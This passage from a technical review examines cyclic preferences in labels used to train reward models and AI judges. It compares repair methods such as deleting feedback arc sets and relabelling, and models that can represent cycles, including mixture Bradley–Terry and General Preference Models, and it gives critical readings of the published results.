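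The training loss doesn't reveal this, because it falls from 0.65 to 0.41 once the labels that contradicted the scores are gone. The loss on the deleted labels rises from 0.82 to 2.00, while assigning equal probability to both answers would give 0.69. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the optimal policy now multiplies the odds of A over C by more than 10^15, compared with about 4,000 before the repair.

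Filtering individual labels is even more drastic. If the team deletes only the eleven labels that favour C over A, the predicted probability that A is preferred to C rises to 98 per cent. If it deletes every label that disagrees with the order A, B, C, the remaining labels are unanimous and the best-fitting scores grow without bound.

Dropping the component avoids inventing a preference between A and C, but it discards the 18 to 2 result, which nobody has reason to doubt. It loses less data when some responses lie outside the cycle. In the five-response graph from the section on finding cycles, dropping the component would still keep A's four wins. But cycles are most common among responses of similar quality, so a team that drops components everywhere will train mostly on easy comparisons.

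### The smallest set of links to remove

With more than three responses, several cycles can share an arrow, so deleting that arrow breaks all of them. A feedback arc set is a set of arrows whose removal leaves no cycles. A minimum feedback arc set is one with the fewest arrows, or with the least total weight if the arrows have weights.

Finding a minimum feedback arc set is equivalent to finding the best order for the responses. If the responses are put in any order and every arrow from a later response to an earlier one is deleted, the remaining arrows all run forward, so they can't form a cycle. Conversely, the responses in any graph without cycles can be ordered so that every arrow runs forward. A minimum feedback arc set therefore consists of the backward arrows in the order that has the fewest of them, or the lowest total weight if the arrows are weighted.

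This links the problem to Kemeny ranking, a voting rule that chooses the order with the fewest disagreements with the votes. Suppose $m$ labels on a pair go one way and $k$ go the other, with $m$ larger. An order that overrules the majority disagrees with $m$ labels instead of $k$, which adds $m-k$ disagreements. If each arrow's weight is this margin, the order whose backward arrows have the smallest total weight is the Kemeny ranking. In the twenty-label example the margins are 16, 12 and 2, so the repair that adds the fewest disagreements gives up C over A.

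The problem is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time. This hardly matters for one prompt. Eight responses have 40,320 possible orders, and a computer can check them all in under a second. Sixteen responses have about 21 trillion, but a program can avoid checking them all by building up from small sets to large ones. For each set, it finds the order that contradicts the fewest arrows. It tries each response in last place, counting the arrows from that response back to the others and adding the minimum already found for the others. Sixteen responses have only 65,536 subsets. The hardness becomes a practical obstacle for leaderboards with hundreds of models.

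### A greedy method, worked through

Two of the main studies nevertheless use a fast approximation that Peter Eades, Xuemin Lin and William Smyth published in 1993. They are Liu and colleagues' study of their method, Topological Consensus Rewards, and *Language Model Preference Evaluation with Multiple Weak Evaluators* by Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2024).

The method orders the responses from both ends. It places any response with no remaining losses next from the front and any response with no remaining wins next from the back. When neither kind exists, it places the response with the most remaining wins minus losses next from the front. It repeats these steps until every response is placed, then deletes every comparison in which a later response beat an earlier one.

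In the five-response graph, A beats every other response, B beats C and D, C beats D and E, D beats E, and E beats B. A has no losses, so the method places it first. Among the remaining four, each response has at least one win and one loss. B and C each have one more win than losses, while D and E each have one fewer. If the method picks B next, the rest follow in the order C, D, E. Only the preference for E over B contradicts this ranking, and deleting it removes every cycle.

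If it picks C instead, B, D and E still form a cycle, so the method has to delete one of their three links as well as B over C. Whether it makes one deletion or two therefore depends on how the software breaks a tie. An exact search would have found the single deletion that is enough. It is quick for groups as small as those in Liu and colleagues' training runs (up to eight responses) and Hu and colleagues' response-selection test (ten), but much slower for the 30 models that Hu and colleagues also ranked.

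Liu and colleagues use the same graph to show that a repair can break ties. Counting wins ties B with C and D with E. Deleting the preference for E over B makes wins minus losses 4, 1, 0, −2 and −3, so all five responses get different rewards.

### When every link is equally weak

In the three-response example, two thirds of raters support each link, so any single link is a minimum feedback arc set. Deleting C over A leaves the order A, B, C. Deleting A over B leaves B, C, A, and deleting B over C leaves C, A, B. Each response comes first under one of the three repairs, and collecting more labels won't break the tie between the repairs.

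After the first deletion, Bradley–Terry fits the two remaining pairs perfectly and predicts that A beats C 80 per cent of the time, although two thirds of raters prefer C. The effect is the same as if nobody had compared C with A. In the previous section's example of that case, the policy produced A 99.9 per cent of the time.

The tie-breaking rule is often an accident of how the software was written. Hu and colleagues, for example, use alphabetical order when two responses rank equally. If one model's responses always come first in the file, a rule like this can favour that model in every balanced cycle. A random choice removes the systematic advantage, but it still overrules two thirds of the raters on one pair.

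### Repairing the labels that train an AI judge

Four studies test repairs like these on language models, but none trains a scalar reward model on the repaired labels. Two repair the data that trains an AI judge. A third repairs a judge's verdicts during reinforcement learning. The fourth merges the verdicts of several judges, repairs the merged verdicts, and uses them to choose the best of several responses.

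ELSPR, the method of Yu and colleagues, belongs to the first group. Within each strongly connected component, it counts how often each response wins, ranks the responses by that count, and treats equal counts as ties. It then keeps only the labels that agree with the ranking. In the five-response graph, B and C become tied, D and E become tied, and E's win over B contradicts the ranking. If the judge has to pick a winner, ELSPR would discard the labels on all three pairs, whereas removing a minimum feedback arc set discards only one label. In the three-response example, ELSPR would call all three responses tied and discard all of their labels, which is wasteful but avoids ranking any of them above the others.

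Yu and colleagues had Qwen2.5-Max compare responses from 14 models and used its labels to train a smaller judge, Qwen2.5-7B. Filtering removed about 20 per cent of the labels. They tested the judge on responses from seven other models. With filtering, the share of responses in a cyclic component fell from 64.28 to 50.50 per cent, averaged over five training sets and five test sets. Removing 20 per cent of the labels at random brought no such improvement, so the result depended on which labels were removed.

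Filtering helps less when the judge may declare ties. With training and testing on the same five question sets, it cut the cyclic share by about 3 percentage points on average when ties were allowed, compared with 13 under forced choice. With ties allowed, the share rose on one set. The cyclic share also counts answers that change with the order of the responses, so part of the improvement under forced choice may come from the judge becoming less sensitive to order.

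Agreement with human raters rose only slightly, from 66.5 to 67.1 per cent on a test set of about 650 questions, a difference of roughly four questions. Yu and colleagues report no agreement figure for the judge trained on randomly reduced data, so this gain may have another cause.

In the published version of the study, Yu and colleagues added a check by human annotators, who agreed with each other on 34.4 per cent of the discarded data and 52.6 per cent of the retained data. This shows that the filter finds contested comparisons, but not that the labels were mistakes, because people with different priorities also disagree. In the three-response example, any two of the specialists agree on only one pair in three, and none of them has made an error. Yu and colleagues describe a judge much like the rater who counts criteria, and their filter would delete that judge's cycle too.

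*Aligning with Logic* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) goes further and replaces all the labels. Its method, REPAIR, scores each response by its wins minus its losses, divided by its number of comparisons, then ranks the responses by score and generates new labels from the ranking. In the twenty-label example, the scores are 0.35 for A, −0.10 for B and −0.25 for C. The new labels would therefore rank A above C, and the new data would contain no record of the eleven labels that ranked C above A.

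They tested this on human comparisons of summaries. These were already very consistent, with no cycle in 98.4 per cent of sampled groups of five, perhaps partly because so many pairs had no label. So they flipped 10 per cent of the labels at random, which lowered the figure to 87.6 per cent. They then trained one Llama-3-8B judge on the damaged labels and another on the repaired ones. The second judge was more consistent, with no cycle in 95.4 per cent of groups against 91.9 per cent for the first, but it agreed with human raters no more often (70.1 per cent against 70.3).

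The result is hard to generalize to real cycles. The planted errors were random by design, and the method is best suited to random errors. The repaired set also contained about twice as many comparisons, so the extra data may explain some of the added consistency. If the repair had corrected many of the planted errors, one might also have expected agreement with people to rise.

### Repairing verdicts during reinforcement learning

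Topological Consensus Rewards repairs a judge's verdicts without changing the judge. At each training step, the model writes several responses to a prompt, the judge compares every pair, and the greedy method deletes the backward arrows. Each response's reward is its wins minus its losses among the remaining arrows. The training algorithm then rescales the rewards within the group, so only their relative sizes matter.

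In the main test, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on 1,000 prompts with Qwen3-32B as the judge, repeating each run five times. The table gives average scores on Arena-Hard, judged by GPT-4.1, with standard deviations across runs.

| Treatment of cycles | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|
| Greedy deletion | 52.9 ± 1.1 |
| HodgeRank scores | 52.5 ± 1.0 |
| Delete a random link from each cycle | 51.6 ± 0.9 |
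| No repair, reward is the win rate | 51.6 ± 1.0 |
| Reverse a random link in each cycle | 51.0 ± 1.0 |

Greedy deletion beats no repair by 1.3 points, about twice the standard error of the difference. That gain is not much larger than the 0.9-point difference between HodgeRank and the win rate, which must come from ties or from chance. When a judge has compared every pair and declared no ties, the HodgeRank score is wins minus losses divided by the number of responses. This is a linear function of the win rate, so the two rewards are identical after rescaling.

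Greedy deletion also came out ahead in other runs, by 0.8 to 1.7 points under each of four sets of judge instructions and by 0.6 points with a smaller model and a different training algorithm. A small benefit is therefore plausible. It would have to come from how the method chooses which links to delete, because random deletion also removes every cycle and did not improve results.

Liu and colleagues take reversal's low score as a sign that cycles come from uncertainty rather than firmly held wrong beliefs. The evidence for this is weak. The fair comparison is with random deletion, since both methods choose the link at random, and the gap of 0.6 points is about one standard error. Reversal is also a stronger intervention here than in a Bradley–Terry fit. A reversed link counts as a win for the other response, while a deleted link counts for neither.

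Another approach is to curate the reward model's training data. Skywork-Reward-V2, an open reward model, was trained on 40 million preference pairs that people and AI models curated together. Liu and colleagues used this reward model to train Qwen3-8B, which then scored 50.0 on Arena-Hard, compared with 52.5 when it was trained with repaired verdicts from Qwen3-32B. Unrepaired verdicts from Qwen3-32B gave a score of 51.9, so the repair explains at most 0.6 of the 2.5-point difference. The rest probably reflects the change of judge, and the runs also appear to have used different training algorithms. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about whether curation or deletion deals better with conflicting labels.

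### Merging several judges first

Hu and colleagues add up several judges' verdicts on each pair, then use the greedy method to delete arrows from the merged graph. They rank each response by how many others it can reach along the remaining arrows. The published version of their paper, *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* (2026), calls this method PGED, for preference graph ensemble and denoise.

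In the main test of PGED, Qwen2-72B wrote ten answers to each question and three small models compared them. The answers that PGED selected averaged 56.05 over five benchmarks, compared with 54.87 without the deletion step and 53.73 when taking the answer with the most pairwise votes. Deletion also improved the results of each of four judges used alone, by 0.9 to 2 points.

The version without deletion may be a weak baseline. In a strongly connected component, every response can reach every other, so if that version also ranked responses by reach, they would all tie and the first alphabetically would win. The gains from deletion are also small in absolute terms. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, deletion raised the score from 69.25 to 70.73, a difference of two or three problems.

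Hu and colleagues also used PGED to select training data, picking the best of eight responses to each of 5,000 UltraFeedback prompts and fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on the selection. The fine-tuned model's average reward-model score was 67.17, against 66.65 when they picked the longest response instead. They don't report a version of this test without deletion, so the results don't separate the effect of deleting links from that of combining judges.

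Merging can create cycles as well as remove them. If the three judges behaved like the three specialists, each would give a consistent order, but the merged graph would be a cycle with equal weights. The deletion step would then produce an arbitrary winner, even though no judge had made a mistake.

### What the assumption of random errors justifies

The theory behind these repairs assumes that the responses have one true order and that each label departs from it independently. Suppose every label is right with the same probability $p$, above one half. The probability of the recorded labels under a given order is then

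$$p^{\,\text{agreements}}\,(1-p)^{\,\text{disagreements}},$$

which is highest for the order with the fewest disagreements. Under this assumption, the Kemeny ranking is the most probable true order, and the labels it overrules are the best guess at the errors.

The assumption can be checked when pairs have repeated labels, and it fails in the twenty-label example. If the true order is A, B, C, then 2 of the 20 labels are wrong for A against B, 4 for B against C, and 11 for A against C. Equal error rates would produce differences this large about 4 times in 1,000. Letting the error rate vary with the quality gap fits the labels even less well, because A and C have the largest gap and should then have the fewest errors.

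Even where the assumption holds, a small graph provides little evidence about which labels are wrong. Suppose three responses have one label per pair, and each label is correct with probability $p$. If the labels form a cycle, a method that deletes one of them removes a wrong label with probability $(2-p)/3$. When labels are right 80 per cent of the time, this is 40 per cent, so the method deletes a correct label more often than a wrong one.

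Larger groups of responses make serious errors easier to detect, because each such error contradicts many other labels. If a judge prefers the worst of eight responses to the best, each of the six in between forms a three-cycle with those two if the judge compares it correctly with both. An error between neighbours in the true order is much harder to catch. If it is the only error, the labels still form a consistent ranking with the two responses swapped, so there is no cycle.

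Liu and colleagues simulated groups of 8 to 12 responses and found that 85 per cent of the links their method deleted were errors, compared with 20 per cent of all links. With eight responses, 76 per cent of the deleted links were errors. These simulations show that the method finds random errors when they are the only source of cycles, but can't show how often that is the case. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the method may remove valid preferences when a cycle is genuine.

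Hu and colleagues prove that merging enough judges recovers the true order with high probability, provided that each judge errs independently and less than half the time. For a complete ranking with $M$ pairs and $N$ judges, their lower bound on that probability becomes

$$1 - 2M e^{-N\epsilon^2/2},$$

where $\epsilon$ is how far each judge's accuracy exceeds one half. With ten responses and judges that are right 80 per cent of the time, the bound reaches 95 per cent at 167 judges. For the three judges in the experiment it is below zero, so it guarantees nothing, although three judges may still do well in practice. Independence is the more doubtful condition. If all the judges favour long answers, merging reinforces the bias, and deletion leaves it in place because a preference for length produces a consistent order.

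Hu and colleagues infer from the gains on their benchmarks that most cycles are noise. But a repair can raise a score without correcting any errors. Four of their five benchmarks have answers that a test or an answer key can check, so right answers do rank above wrong ones, and a method that imposes an order has an advantage. Open-ended requests may have no such order. On Arena-Hard, the score measures how highly GPT-4.1 rates the trained model's responses. If a repair resolves a conflict between accuracy and brevity in favour of accuracy, and GPT-4.1 also rates accuracy above brevity, the score will rise even though the raters who wanted brevity were not mistaken.

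Relabelling the deleted links would be a more direct test. If the deleted labels were errors, new labels should mostly go the other way. If the pairs were close calls, new labels should split about evenly, and if the cycle is real, they should mostly repeat the deleted preference. The human check by Yu and colleagues is the closest to this. The judge's labels matched human preferences 80.6 per cent of the time in the data the researchers kept and 51.2 per cent in the data they discarded. Close calls would produce the second figure if annotators had two options. This supports leaving such labels out of a judge's training data or recording them as ties, but not training on the opposite preference. For a reward model, recording a tie is safer than deleting the label, because a Bradley–Terry model still assigns a preference to the pair after a deletion.

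## Separating the criteria, raters or contexts behind a cycle

Deleting a label or replacing it with a tie loses some of the information raters gave. If a cycle comes from mixing labels from different criteria, raters or contexts, a team can keep every label by finding out which of these differ and fitting separate scores to each group of labels. In the three-response example, splitting the labels by rater recovers the three specialists' consistent orders, each of which a scalar reward can represent.

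The split explains the cycle but does not determine a winner. To answer a user whose priorities are unknown, the system still has to combine the three rewards, and equal weights leave the responses tied. If accuracy counts for 40 per cent and the other two criteria for 30 per cent each, the order is A, B, C. If clarity counts for 40 per cent instead, the order is B, C, A. A later section discusses who should set the weights.

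Combining rewards fitted to separate groups of labels can give a different ranking from fitting one reward to the pooled labels. In an example from *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, a third of users strongly want long summaries, a third strongly want short ones, and a third slightly prefer a medium length. Averaging the three groups' rewards gives 1.33 for both long and short and 1 for medium, but a single reward fitted to the pooled labels ranks medium first.

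### Splitting by something the dataset records

If the dataset records a variable that might explain the cycles, such as the rater, criterion or version of the instructions, the team can recount the cycles within each group. A lower count is weak evidence by itself, because smaller groups contain fewer cycles anyway. If each pair has three labels and each label falls at random into one of three groups, any one group has labels on all three pairs of a triple only about 35 per cent of the time. Most cycles would therefore disappear from that group even if the variable had nothing to do with them.

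The real split should therefore be compared with random splits of the same size. A simple method is to shuffle the group names among the labels of each pair, so that every group keeps the same number of labels on every pair, and then recount the cycles. This is repeated a few thousand times. The three specialists each gave one label per pair. Their real split has no cycles, but neither do 6 of the 27 equally likely shuffles (22 per cent), so one prompt is weak evidence. If a second prompt with the same pattern also has no cycles when split by rater, the chance of shuffles removing the cycles from both prompts is just under 5 per cent.

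Splitting labels by criterion can remove a cycle without showing that the criteria explain it. Suppose raters compare each pair on a different criterion, as in the earlier example, and each label records only the deciding criterion. Each group then contains only one pair, so no group can contain a cycle. Shuffling the criterion tags within each pair reveals the problem, because all the labels on a pair have the same tag and the shuffled data are identical to the real data. Testing whether criteria explain the cycle requires raters to judge every pair on every criterion.

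Presentation order needs a different treatment, because a bias towards the response shown first can create or hide a cycle within one order. If the software always shows the responses alphabetically, this bias pushes the labels towards ranking A above B and B above C. Chawla and colleagues check each order separately and also average each pair's win rates across the two orders, which removes a constant bias towards one position.

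### Inferring groups that nobody recorded

If the dataset doesn't record the variable, a mixture Bradley–Terry model can try to infer it. The model assumes that $K$ hidden groups produced the labels, each with its own scores. Chawla and colleagues use a version that allows for guessing:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k\left[\frac{\alpha_k}{2} + (1-\alpha_k)\,\sigma(r_{k,A} - r_{k,B})\right].$$

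Here $\pi_k$ is the share of labels from group $k$, $r_{k,A}$ is that group's score for A, and $\alpha_k$ is how often the group picks at random. A group, or component, can be a set of people or one of several preference orders that a single language model follows on different occasions.

Within each component, preferences follow one order. The mixture can still contain a cycle because it averages probabilities, and the log-odds of an average need not sum to zero around a loop. Suppose each of the three specialists prefers a response to the next one in their own order nine times in ten. Under Bradley–Terry, they then prefer their first choice to their last 81 times in 82. Pooling the specialists equally gives a cycle with about 60 per cent support for each link. Two groups cannot produce a cycle if each is unanimous, because the larger group's preference then wins every pair.

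### Seven language models and four tasks

Chawla and colleagues applied this model to seven open-weight language models. They asked each one to compare every pair among 50 items in four tasks: which joke is funnier, which person to sacrifice to a runaway car, which US city has more people, and which isotope has the longer half-life. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

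Their test rejected a single noisy order in nearly all cases. They fitted a curve that predicts each pair's win rate from the gap between the two items' average win rates, simulated 1,000 datasets from it, and checked whether the real answers fell further short of strong stochastic transitivity than the simulated ones. Their conclusion that no single order with independent noise can explain the data is a little too strong, because average win rates only approximate the underlying scores, and their derivation relies on those scores being close together.

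The excess over the simulated shortfall was significant within each of eight conditions (four prompts, each in two orders), but its size varied widely. It was about 9 percentage points for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas and 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations.

They then fitted mixtures of up to five components. The table shows the effective number of components, which is 1 if one component has all the weight and 3 if three share it equally. Asterisks mark fits that did not converge properly.

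| Chooser | Moral dilemmas | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64* | 2.99 | 4.08 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49* | 4.86 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 1.88 | 3.03 | 4.48 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 2.97* |
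| People | 2.57 | – | – | – |

The human answers to the moral dilemmas split into three components. The largest, with 59 per cent of the weight, represents a tendency to save children and pregnant women. The second, with 26 per cent, represents a minority preference for law-abiding and high-status people, such as doctors and executives, that a single ranking would hide.

Not every component represents a set of values. Four of the seven models have at least two components on city populations, where there are right answers. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranks Denver, the 19th largest US city, third in two components and 41st in the largest one. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion. A team training a reward model would need to correct the judge in such cases, rather than keep both sides as it would for a split over values.

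The mixture also leaves some inconsistency unexplained. In eight of the 28 model-task combinations, the fitted mixture had essentially one component even though the answers had failed the single-order test. A single component always satisfies strong stochastic transitivity, so something else must produce the violations in those eight cases.

Chawla and colleagues checked for overfitting by withholding all the comparisons for a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicting them from the rest. The mixture predicted at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry model in most cases, with the largest gains on moral dilemmas and half-lives. The gain was small or absent on jokes and city populations, although the table shows several components for many models there. Those extra components may reflect the particular pairs in the data more than the model's preferences.

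The highest numbers in the table are the least certain. In tests on synthetic data, recovery got worse with five components. In one example, the fit got the rough order of the scores right but misjudged their exact values, especially in the smaller components, and underestimated the guessing rate. Chawla and colleagues describe recovery as reliable up to four components, but the tests they report used one, two, three and five. A result such as 4.89 is also close to the limit of five they imposed, so the true number could be higher.

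### Why pooled labels may not identify the groups

A mixture can fit the data well and still describe the wrong groups. Suppose raters split evenly on all three pairs of A, B and C. Half might hold the order A, B, C and half the reverse, or half might hold B, C, A and half its reverse. Both populations produce the same win rates, so we can't distinguish them from pooled data, however much we collect.

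Aledo, Domínguez and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering latent consensus in heterogeneous populations*, look for the mixture of strict orders closest to a table of pooled win rates. For three responses A, B and C, an exact match exists if the shares preferring A to B, B to C and C to A add up to between 1 and 2. This follows from applying the triangle inequality in both directions around the loop.

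The three-response example is at the upper limit, where only one mixture of consistent orders fits. Every order in the mixture must agree with two links of the cycle, the most a consistent order can. Only the three specialists' orders do, and each must have a third of the weight. This answer is unique only if every rater is consistent. As in Birnbaum's example of imaginary people, someone whose preferences are cyclic every time can produce almost the same totals.

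The twenty-label example has a total of 2.25, which is over the limit. The closest mixtures miss by 25 percentage points in total across the three pairs, compared with 75 for the Bradley–Terry fit. But many mixtures are equally close, and the share of raters who hold the order A, B, C is 45 per cent in some and 70 per cent in others.

A total above 2 does not imply a cycle either. The earlier variant in which A beats C by 11 to 9 has no cycle, but its total is still 2.15. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* (2026) states more generally that neither weak stochastic transitivity nor the mixture condition implies the other.

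Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models*, prove a more hopeful result for Bradley–Terry mixtures: exact win rates determine the parameters of a two-component mixture except in rare special cases. This cannot help with a typical prompt because a small set of responses has too few pairs. Four responses have six win rates, but two components have seven free parameters (three score gaps per component and one mixture weight). Two components need at least five responses, and three need at least seven. Chawla and colleagues had 1,225 pairs for each task, which provides many more win rates for fitting a mixture.

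### What to ask raters instead

Raters can supply the missing information if each answers more than one question. According to Raheja and Pochhi, pairwise preferences alone cannot identify hidden annotator types, and rankings of three or more responses are needed. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, likewise argue that three-way preferences are necessary. A ranking shows which pairwise preferences the same rater holds. In the case where every pair splits evenly, one ranking from each rater would distinguish between the two possible populations.

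A ranking cannot contain a cycle, so it would hide a cycle in a single rater's own preferences. Asking the same rater to compare all three pairs separately reveals both the rater's type and any cycle.

Repeating a question helps with a different ambiguity. If raters split evenly on a pair, they may belong to two fixed camps, they may all be choosing at random, or they may all consider the responses tied and be guessing because the form requires an answer. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous choices between two options cannot distinguish these cases. Their remedy is to compare how often two different raters disagree with how often one rater disagrees with their own earlier answer. Twice the difference measures lasting disagreement:

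$$\tau = 2\,(D_{\text{different raters}} - D_{\text{same rater}}).$$

On an evenly split pair, different raters disagree half the time. If individuals change their answers 10 per cent of the time when asked again, $\tau$ is 0.8, close to the maximum of 1 for two groups whose members never change their answers. If they change their answers half the time, $\tau$ is zero. Distinguishing random choice from a hidden tie requires a tie option, because asking raters the same question again cannot separate the two.

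The formula assumes that a rater's two answers are independent apart from the rater's stable preferences. A rater who remembers the first answer and repeats it will look more settled than they are, so the repeats should be spaced apart. Saravanan and colleagues tested the method only on synthetic data. The method also works one pair at a time, so a high $\tau$ on every link shows lasting disagreement, but not that the disagreement causes the cycle. To show that, the team still needs each rater's answers to all three pairs.

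### Separate rewards for groups or individuals

When the data include rater identities, a team can group similar raters and fit a reward model to each group. Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, tried this on 971 comparisons from 60 simulated raters, who preferred concise, detailed or technical responses. A single pooled model agreed with the raters 46.9 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing. Separate models for three inferred groups agreed 67.9 per cent of the time, although those groups only partly matched the true ones (0.44, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance). Real raters are likely to be harder to separate, because the simulated groups had built-in target lengths and differed sharply.

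Reward Basis Decomposition, a method from Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, gives each user their own weights. User $u$'s reward is

$$r_u(x,y) = e(x,y)^\top V(\bar w + \delta_u).$$

An existing reward model turns the prompt and response into a vector of 4,096 numbers, $e(x,y)$. The columns of $V$ are a few directions in that vector space, which all users share. The weights $\bar w$ describe the population's common preferences, and $\delta_u$ describes how one user departs from them. Weights can be negative, so one user can reward what another penalises. Each user has a scalar reward, so one user's modelled preferences can't form a cycle. Any cycle in the model's pooled preferences therefore comes from differences between users.

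Setting every $\delta_u$ to zero tests whether the individual weights help. On Community Alignment, where the sampled users had a median of 225 comparisons each, this changed accuracy on new comparisons by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The result was the same when the test included only users with at least 200 comparisons. On PRISM, too, a user's own reward predicted their choices no better than the reward of another user chosen at random.

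A result like this could mean that the method misses individual preferences. Eldagla and colleagues tested this by creating 60 synthetic users with known, conflicting preferences. A single shared reward predicted 52 per cent of these users' choices on new prompts, while individual rewards predicted 91 per cent. When the team also planted two opposing groups in PRISM's real response data, accuracy rose from 54 to 83 per cent.

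These checks make it unlikely that the real datasets contain strong individual differences of the planted kind. Weaker differences, or ones that the 4,096 numbers don't capture, could still exist. Even among the synthetic users, the method matched only about half to their own planted preferences. Eldagla and colleagues did not look for cycles, but their check is useful before any split by user. If the individual terms don't improve predictions on new data, there is little reason to train separate rewards on them.

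### Too many groups, or only one rater

Aledo and colleagues prove that adding groups to a mixture never worsens its best fit to its training data, because an extra group can have zero weight. With four responses, seven orders are enough to match the best fit of any mixture of orders, whether the pattern in the labels is real or noise. Personal weights can also overfit. In a comparison by Eldagla and colleagues, an earlier method called LoRe predicted 99.5 per cent of the choices it was trained on but 61 per cent of new ones, slightly below the reward model it started from. The number of groups should therefore depend on how well the mixture predicts held-out data. Withholding whole pairs is a stricter test than withholding scattered labels.

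Splitting by rater also fails when one person's own preferences are cyclic. The rater who counts criteria gives the same cyclic answers every time, so there are no hidden groups to separate. Asking that rater to judge each criterion separately gives three consistent orders, which a team could train on with weights it chooses. However, no fixed weights would reproduce the rater's overall verdicts.

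## Preference models that can represent a cycle

A model that gives each response one score cannot reproduce the overall verdicts of the rater who counts criteria.

### Scoring pairs instead of single responses

A pair model takes a prompt and two responses together as input and returns the probability that the first response is better. Its predictions don't have to fit a single ranking, so it can learn that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. An AI judge that compares two responses is also a pair model.

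*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* points out two drawbacks of pair models. First, a pair model has to run on every pair of responses, while a reward model runs once per response, so 64 responses take 2,016 runs instead of 64. Second, a pair model's output depends on which response comes first, even when training shuffles the order, and averaging both orders doubles the number of runs.

### One vector per response

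The General Preference Model, which the same paper introduced, avoids both problems. It runs once per response, like a reward model, but returns a short list of numbers (a vector) instead of a single score. A fixed formula then compares any two vectors. In the smallest version, response $i$ gets two numbers, $x_i$ and $y_i$, and the log-odds of preferring $i$ to $j$ are

$$s(i \succ j) = \lambda\,(x_i y_j - y_i x_j),$$

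where $\lambda$ is a scale that the model computes from the prompt. Swapping the two responses changes only the sign, a property called skew-symmetry. The probabilities of A over B and B over A therefore always add up to one, and presentation order has no effect.

If both vectors have length 1, the bracket equals the sine of the angle from $i$ to $j$, measured anticlockwise. Each response then beats everything in the half-circle ahead of it. If A is at 0 degrees, B at 120 and C at 240, the angles from A to B, B to C and C to A are all 120 degrees, and the sine of 120 degrees is 0.866. The three-response example needs log-odds of log 2, or 0.693, on every link, so the scale must be 0.693/0.866, about 0.80. The model then gives each of the three preferences a probability of exactly two thirds, which no scalar reward can do.

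Bradley–Terry is a special case. If every $y$ is 1 and $\lambda$ is 1, the formula reduces to $x_i - x_j$, a difference of scores.

Larger versions use several such pairs of numbers, each with its own scale, and add up the results. With $2n$ numbers per response, the model can match any table of log-odds among $n$ responses. One way to do this is to set each response's $n$ $x$ numbers to half its log-odds against each response, and its $n$ $y$ numbers to 1 in its own position and 0 elsewhere. The formula then subtracts half the log-odds of $j$ over $i$ from half the log-odds of $i$ over $j$, which gives the full log-odds of $i$ over $j$.

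This flexibility also lets a model fit noise. In the twenty-label example, a model with free vectors fits the 11 to 9 result for C over A as closely as the 18 to 2 result for A over B, although the labels barely support a preference for C over A.

The published version sets every vector to length 1 to keep training stable. With two numbers per vector, the log-odds of the strongest link in a cycle of three then can't exceed the sum of the other two. The twenty-label example exceeds this limit, because 2.20 is more than 1.39 plus 0.20. Four numbers per vector are enough, because a vector can put its remaining length in a position that doesn't affect the score.

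### Adding a scalar reward back

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, combine the two approaches. Their Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model gives each response a scalar reward and a vector, and adds the two comparisons:

$$s(i \succ j) = r_i - r_j + \lambda\,(x_i y_j - y_i x_j).$$

This builds the Hodge decomposition's split into the model. In the twenty-label example, the least-squares scores of 0.67, −0.27 and −0.40 can serve as the rewards. Unit vectors 120 degrees apart, with a scale of 1.46, supply the remaining 1.26 on each link, so the model fits all three log-odds exactly.

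Huang and colleagues justify the extra reward with a case that the earlier model, which gives each response two numbers, cannot represent. Suppose a fourth response, D, beats A, B and C, which still form a cycle. In the earlier model, D beats only the responses in the half-circle ahead of it, and responses that form a cycle cannot all fit in one half-circle. In the hybrid model, D can beat all three if its reward is high enough. With a scale of 0.80, the cyclic term can reduce D's lead over each response by at most 0.80, so D wins if its reward exceeds each of theirs by more than that.

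The argument is weaker for longer vectors. Huang and colleagues show that four numbers can represent a cycle and a response that beats every member of it, with two numbers for the cycle and two for the winner's advantage. They then claim that for any fixed vector length, some cycle cannot be represented together with such a winner. But their proof fixes the vectors of the cycle's members in advance, building each one by repeating a pair of numbers, and shows that no further vector beats them all. This rules out a winner only for that choice of vectors, because the four-number construction can represent the same preferences if the vectors are free to vary.

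An explicit reward may still make such cases easier to learn. Huang and colleagues built a test from UltraFeedback in which one response beats three others that form a cycle. The hybrid model and the four-number General Preference Model both learned which response was best before they learned the cycle. This first stage raised accuracy from 50 to about 75 per cent, because three of the six pairs involve that response. The hybrid model finished it sooner and ended with higher accuracy. The two-number version of the General Preference Model failed to learn the cycle.

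### When the two parts really separate

The reward can be read as a response's quality, and the vector as its part in cycles, only if the vectors for each prompt average to zero, a condition that Huang and colleagues state. A response's average cyclic term against all the others is its own vector combined with their average vector. If the average vector is zero, the cyclic part gives no response an overall advantage. If it is not, some responses gain from the cyclic part against nearly all the others, and the vector carries some of the reward.

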